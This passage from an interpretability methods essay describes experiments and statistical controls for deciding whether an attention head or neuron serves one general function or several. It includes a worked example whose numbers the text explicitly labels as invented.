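The score must also penalise vague descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers several tests, including what may be the most common one, in which people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether a description fits them. Suppose a head is active on 100 of 10,000 passages. A vague description fits all 100 and 4,900 others, while a precise one fits 80 of them and 20 others. On the common test, the vague description scores 100% and the precise one 80%. A better score divides the number of passages that both fit the description and activate the head by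 the number that do at least one. The vague description then scores 2% and the precise one 67%.

If the general description loses, it may just be badly worded. Researchers can revise it and try again, but they need new texts for each attempt.

### Contexts that only the general description covers

The two descriptions make the same predictions for stories and multiple-choice questions, so texts for which their predictions differ, like the form that requires a country mentioned earlier, are more informative. Researchers also need texts that the general description excludes, such as a story that is about to introduce a new character.

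Suppose the head is active on 5% of all kinds of text, and researchers choose ten new kinds that the general description covers. If the description were irrelevant, the chance of the head being active on at least eight of them would be about one in 600 million. A list of separate functions could explain this result only if researchers added at least eight entries after seeing it.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests neurons in a similar way, by constructing inputs from a hypothesised concept and observing the neuron's response. It warns that a neuron's highest activations may be no higher than its average, in which case the neuron may have no well-defined function. Researchers should therefore also measure the response to unrelated text.

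A description must specify in advance what counts as a match. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. It matched the "ee" sound at the end of a line and then copied the line break, much as an ordinary induction head copies the next word. A new poem could contradict the description "matches line endings that rhyme", whereas "matches similar things" would fit almost any case.

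The general description may still be correct if the head is inactive in a new context. Earlier components may have failed to detect that the form requires a country, so the head never received the signal. Researchers can check this by looking for the signal in the residual stream or by inserting it.

### Exchanging activations

The cross-task exchange needs a scale. Researchers can insert three queries into the same story and measure how much attention the right name receives each time:

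transfer = (a_other − a_inactive) / (a_same − a_inactive)

Here a_other is the attention when the query comes from a multiple-choice question, a_same when it comes from another story, and a_inactive when it comes from a text where the head does nothing. A transfer of 1 suggests that stories and questions share a matching rule, and 0 suggests that they have separate rules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that exchanges distinguish between explanations better than ablation does.

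Attention weights can hide a partial mismatch. In the earlier example, the name scored 8 and the first token scored 4. If a query from a question lowered the name's score to 6, the name would still get 88% of the attention, for a transfer of 0.90. Researchers should therefore report the raw scores too. An intermediate score could mean that the two contexts share one imperfect rule, or that they have two rules with overlapping directions.

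Moving the head's whole output instead shows which later components respond to the option letter as they do to the name.

The texts should not share important words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that a shared word raises the scores used to measure superposition, even when its meaning differs between the texts. The effect appeared in attention outputs at every layer of the models tested. For example, if both queries came from the word "is", a successful exchange might reflect that word rather than a general rule.

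### Replacing the component with parts

If a component has several functions, researchers should be able to replace it with several simpler parts. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, did this for neurons in vision networks. They took the images that activated a neuron most and calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed:

c = W ⊙ q

Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights, W, by the previous layer's activations, q, entry by entry (W ⊙ q) gives the contribution of each earlier neuron. The method then groups images with similar contributions and splits the neuron into one part per group. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans should produce three groups. If one group depends on an earlier neuron much more than the others do, its part receives that whole connection; otherwise, the parts share it equally.

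The parts' weights add up to the original weights, so the parts together reproduce the neuron exactly on every image. This is useful for editing a network, but it is not evidence that the neuron has several functions. For example, the neuron ReLU(x + y − 3) has only one function, which is to track a sum. If x and y are never large together in the test inputs, the method would still split it into x − 1.5 and y − 1.5, which always add up to x + y − 3.

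A stricter test gives each part its own ReLU, so that each has to become active from its own input alone. The parts are then ReLU(x − 3) and ReLU(y − 3). Both output 0 when x and y are both 2, so they fail to reproduce the neuron's activation. Independent parts would do much better for a neuron that responds to poetry and dice, because the two subjects rarely occur together.

For attention heads, Luger and colleagues propose finding weights for three replacement heads that each isolate one behaviour of the line-width head, and checking that together they reproduce its output. Researchers could also remove each replacement separately. Removing the one for years should eliminate the attention from "776" to "1" without changing the attention between line breaks.

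Such clean separation is not guaranteed. Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For addition, this eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, it harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

The replacement heads need their own query and key weights. If they all kept the original attention pattern, researchers could divide the OV circuit any way they liked and the outputs would still sum to the original output. Even with separate weights, researchers can split a head that has one matching rule. One replacement can respond only to names and another only to options, and the pair will reproduce the original on stories and questions. But it will fail on forms and when a query from a question is paired with a key from a story. The replacements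 therefore also need to pass the tests on new contexts and exchanged activations.

Each replacement should be a full-sized head. Luger and colleagues suspect that even a large number of single-direction heads cannot approximate every real head. They also expect a good decomposition to represent the line-width head as three features but the answer-selection head as one feature with many directions.

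### Activating the functions together

Features in superposition interfere when they are active at the same time. But two functions in an attention head can interfere even without superposition, because attention weights sum to one. If a name and an option both have a score of 8, each gets just under 50% of the attention instead of the 98% it would get without the other. To measure superposition separately, researchers can add the head's two usual outputs to the residual stream and check whether later components still read each one correctly.

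However, a change in what a later component reads is not necessarily harmful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this problem in a network with a known answer in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They report that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the network was supposed to learn.

Turner and colleagues then applied the idea to a one-layer language model. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. But this connection affects the model's predictions only about a thousandth as much as the most effective connections from "IN", because other signals outweigh it. The researchers therefore measured how much each connection changed the predictions and whether removing it raised or lowered the loss. Removing the 70% of connections with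 the least effect on predictions increased the loss by only 0.01.

Replacing each neuron with independent parts and measuring the change in loss could also distinguish the neuron that tracks x + y from the one that responds to poetry and dice. Both neurons add their inputs before applying the ReLU, so both can become active when two inputs are moderately strong. This joint response is correct for the first neuron, so the replacement would raise the loss. For the second, a poem that briefly mentions dice may activate the neuron by mistake, in which case the replacement would lower the loss or leave it unchanged.

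This test requires a lot of text, because unrelated features rarely occur together and a single connection often helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Researchers can combine features artificially, but interference that appears only in those combinations may never matter in practice. Shone and Dunlap avoided this problem by sampling what neurons contribute in real use.

### Retraining with more capacity

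In Cammarata's retrained vision networks, a broad car neuron divided into neurons for particular kinds of car when the network had more room. Researchers could look for a similar division in language models by training two small ones on the same data, one with 12 heads per layer and the other with 24. If a head with one general function in the first model is divided into several in the second, those heads should handle narrower kinds of the same thing. If the original head combined unrelated features because space was limited, those features should end up in different heads.

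Head 5 in one network does not correspond to head 5 in another, so researchers would have to match heads by their behaviour. They should also train several networks of each size, since the division of work between heads can vary between training runs.

If two functions share a head without interfering with each other, adding capacity might not separate them, because sharing does no harm. So if a head's behaviors stay together when capacity is added, that is weak evidence that the head has a single function.

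### Matched pairs of networks

The missing benchmark needs two kinds of network pairs. In an easy pair, one network has a head with a general copying rule, and the other has a head with separate rules for stories and questions. The two heads behave identically on stories and questions but differently on forms. In a hard pair, the second head has enough separate rules to behave like the first on every kind of text, so only tests inside the network, such as exchanging queries, can tell them apart.

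For example, the general head could turn every kind of relevant content into the key (1, 0, 0, …), while the head with several functions could use a separate perpendicular direction for each kind. With 64 dimensions, that head has room for 64 such rules. Researchers could extend the benchmark to functions in superposition by making the heads' outputs overlap, and to fragments by dividing the general rule among several heads.

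Researchers could compile these networks from programs or train networks to follow the programs. They could also start from the method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which trains models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. The circuits in these models are easier to read, but the models are less capable.

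The people running the tests should not know which network is which. Suppose a method finds several functions in 10 of 100 heads that have one, and in 80 of 100 that have several. If 20% of the heads in a real model have several functions, a report of several functions will be correct 67% of the time:

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.67

If 90% of the heads have several functions, it will be correct 99% of the time. The method's true false alarm rate could also plausibly be between about 6% and 17%, given 10 errors in 100 networks.

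These rates may not hold for language models, whose heads are messier than planted ones. The benchmark's designers also have to decide what counts as one function when they write the programs.

### What each case predicts

The table gives the expected result for each of the four cases.

| Experiment | One general function | Several, without superposition | Several, with superposition | A fragment |
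|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description against list | General description wins | List wins | List wins | Both do badly unless they describe the whole group |
| New contexts | Active in most | Inactive | Inactive, apart from interference | Weak response, clear only in the group's total |
| Exchanged activations | Work across contexts | Fail across contexts | Fail or partly work | Work only if the whole group's activations move |
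| Replacement parts | Fail on new contexts | Reproduce the component, and each is removable alone | Reproduce the component, but removing one affects how later components read another | No simple parts, but several components combine into one simple unit |
| Functions active together | Joint response is useful | Later components read both correctly | Later components confuse them | Joint response is useful but incomplete |
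| More capacity | Stays whole or divides into finer kinds | May stay together | Divides into unrelated functions | May gather in fewer components |
| Correct verdict on a matched network | One function | Several separate functions | Several overlapping functions | Part of one function |

For a neuron, researchers can distinguish the two middle columns only by including other neurons.

### Controls

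The test results mean little unless they are compared with results for a component that has no relevant function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a BERT language model with random weights. Its activations on 300 film reviews appeared to indicate whether each review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the weak correlations, but a simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance.

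Researchers should repeat their tests on a network with random weights, and on the trained network with only the layer they are studying randomised. If the result remains, it probably comes from information in the component's inputs. Running the tests on partly trained versions of the network can show whether the result appears when the component becomes useful.

Random directions provide another control. Mohapatra and Bassett shuffled the dimensions of their edits and randomly flipped some of the signs, which kept the size of each edit but removed its meaning. In a query exchange, a shuffled query would show how much attention shifts when the head receives any unfamiliar vector.

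With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. That works for a single test of one head, but a researcher who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at that level should expect about seven false positives. Dividing the threshold by 144 corrects for this, but then each head needs at least 2,879 random versions.

Repeated prompts can also make a result look more certain than it is. Prompts with the same names are not independent, so Mohapatra and Bassett treated them as one group when they calculated their margins of error.

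Ablations need a random comparison too. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mixture of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without circuit) / intact accuracy

Suppose accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 70% with the random set removed and 40% with the circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is 33%. The raw drop of 50 points would exaggerate its importance, since removing almost any set of that size lowers accuracy by 20 points.

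Researchers should fix their thresholds before the experiment. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) calls a head polysemantic if switching it off changes the model's representation of several features, such as colour and shape, by more than a set threshold. If a head's effects were 0.12 on colour and 0.08 on shape, it would be polysemantic at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.10. Even with a carefully chosen threshold, this test would not show that the head has separate functions, because one general function can also affect both features.

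The same applies to choosing which activations to count. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. Cammarata's 90% estimate depends on the same choice. In small samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata found that closer to 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

Finally, researchers need to state the alternatives to the explanation they favour. For the copying head, these should include a separate rule for each context, a head that only passes on an answer computed earlier, and a group of heads that perform the function together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence leaves open. It also points out that dropping tests can never reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. Exploratory work doesn't need to follow these rules, but researchers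 should follow them when testing any hypothesis it produces on new data.

### One head with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run the tests on the head that copies names and answers. On new kinds of text, the general description correctly predicts the head's attention in 78% of cases, while the list does so in 41%. The head is active in eight of ten contexts that the general description covers. It is also active in one of ten contexts that the description excludes, computer code, where it attends from a closing bracket to the matching opening one.

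The researchers then look for a division between copying names and copying answers, and for another between copying and matching brackets. When they insert a query from a question into a story, the name gets 89% of the head's attention. It gets 98% with a query from another story, 6% with one from code, and 2% with one from a text where the head is inactive. All the numbers in the table are also invented.

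| Measurement | Names and answers | Copying and brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the query | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Later heads that respond to both outputs | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Effect reproduced by separate parts on familiar text | 94% | 93% |
| Effect reproduced by separate parts on new kinds of text | 55% | 91% |
| Reading error when both outputs are present | 4% | 3% |
| Reading error with a random output of the same size | 4% | 4% |
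| Larger networks that put the two in separate heads | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The head uses a separate rule to match brackets. A query taken from code does not work in a story, later heads use the two outputs differently, and separate parts reproduce the head's behavior even on new text. The two outputs interfere with each other no more than random outputs would, so there is no sign of superposition.

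The evidence about names and answers is mixed. The query transfers well, and separate parts fail on new text, which suggests a single copying rule. But two of the five later heads respond only to names, perhaps because they keep track of who is speaking. In two of the larger networks, one head copies names and another copies everything else. This split fits a general function that divides into more specific ones, but also shows that names can be worth treating separately.

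The most accurate description is that the head selects content by two rules, one for copying and one for brackets, and that some later heads treat copied names as a separate category. A researcher who reported only the number of functions would have to choose between two and three.

### Verdicts that depend on a standard of simplicity

Whether copied names should have a separate rule depends partly on how long that rule is. Suppose separate rules for names and other content make 20 fewer errors on 1,000 examples than a single copying rule. Correcting one error takes about 16 bits: 10 to identify the example and 6 to give the right position. The separate rules therefore save about 320 bits of corrections, and they shorten the total description only if the extra rule takes fewer bits than that to write.

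The result also depends on the amount of text. With 10,000 examples and the same error rates, the separate rules save about 3,900 bits, which is more than the extra bits needed to describe them in either case. With enough text, any distinction that improves predictions even slightly will save more bits than it takes to describe. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how much text to use, or how large an improvement per example justifies a separate function.

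The same choice affects how to classify the suppression of related words by GPT-2's copy-suppression head, which could be a variation on one function or a minor second function. It also affects whether to describe one head or a group, because one head's behavior may be awkward to describe alone but simple to describe as part of what several heads do together.

Researchers can measure whether a query taken from code works in a story, and whether two outputs interfere. The results don't depend on how much complexity they assign to a rule, but researchers still have to decide how much transfer or interference is enough to matter.

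We cannot always choose between explanations by their simplicity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the network turns into each other, so any argument from simplicity for one applies equally to the other.
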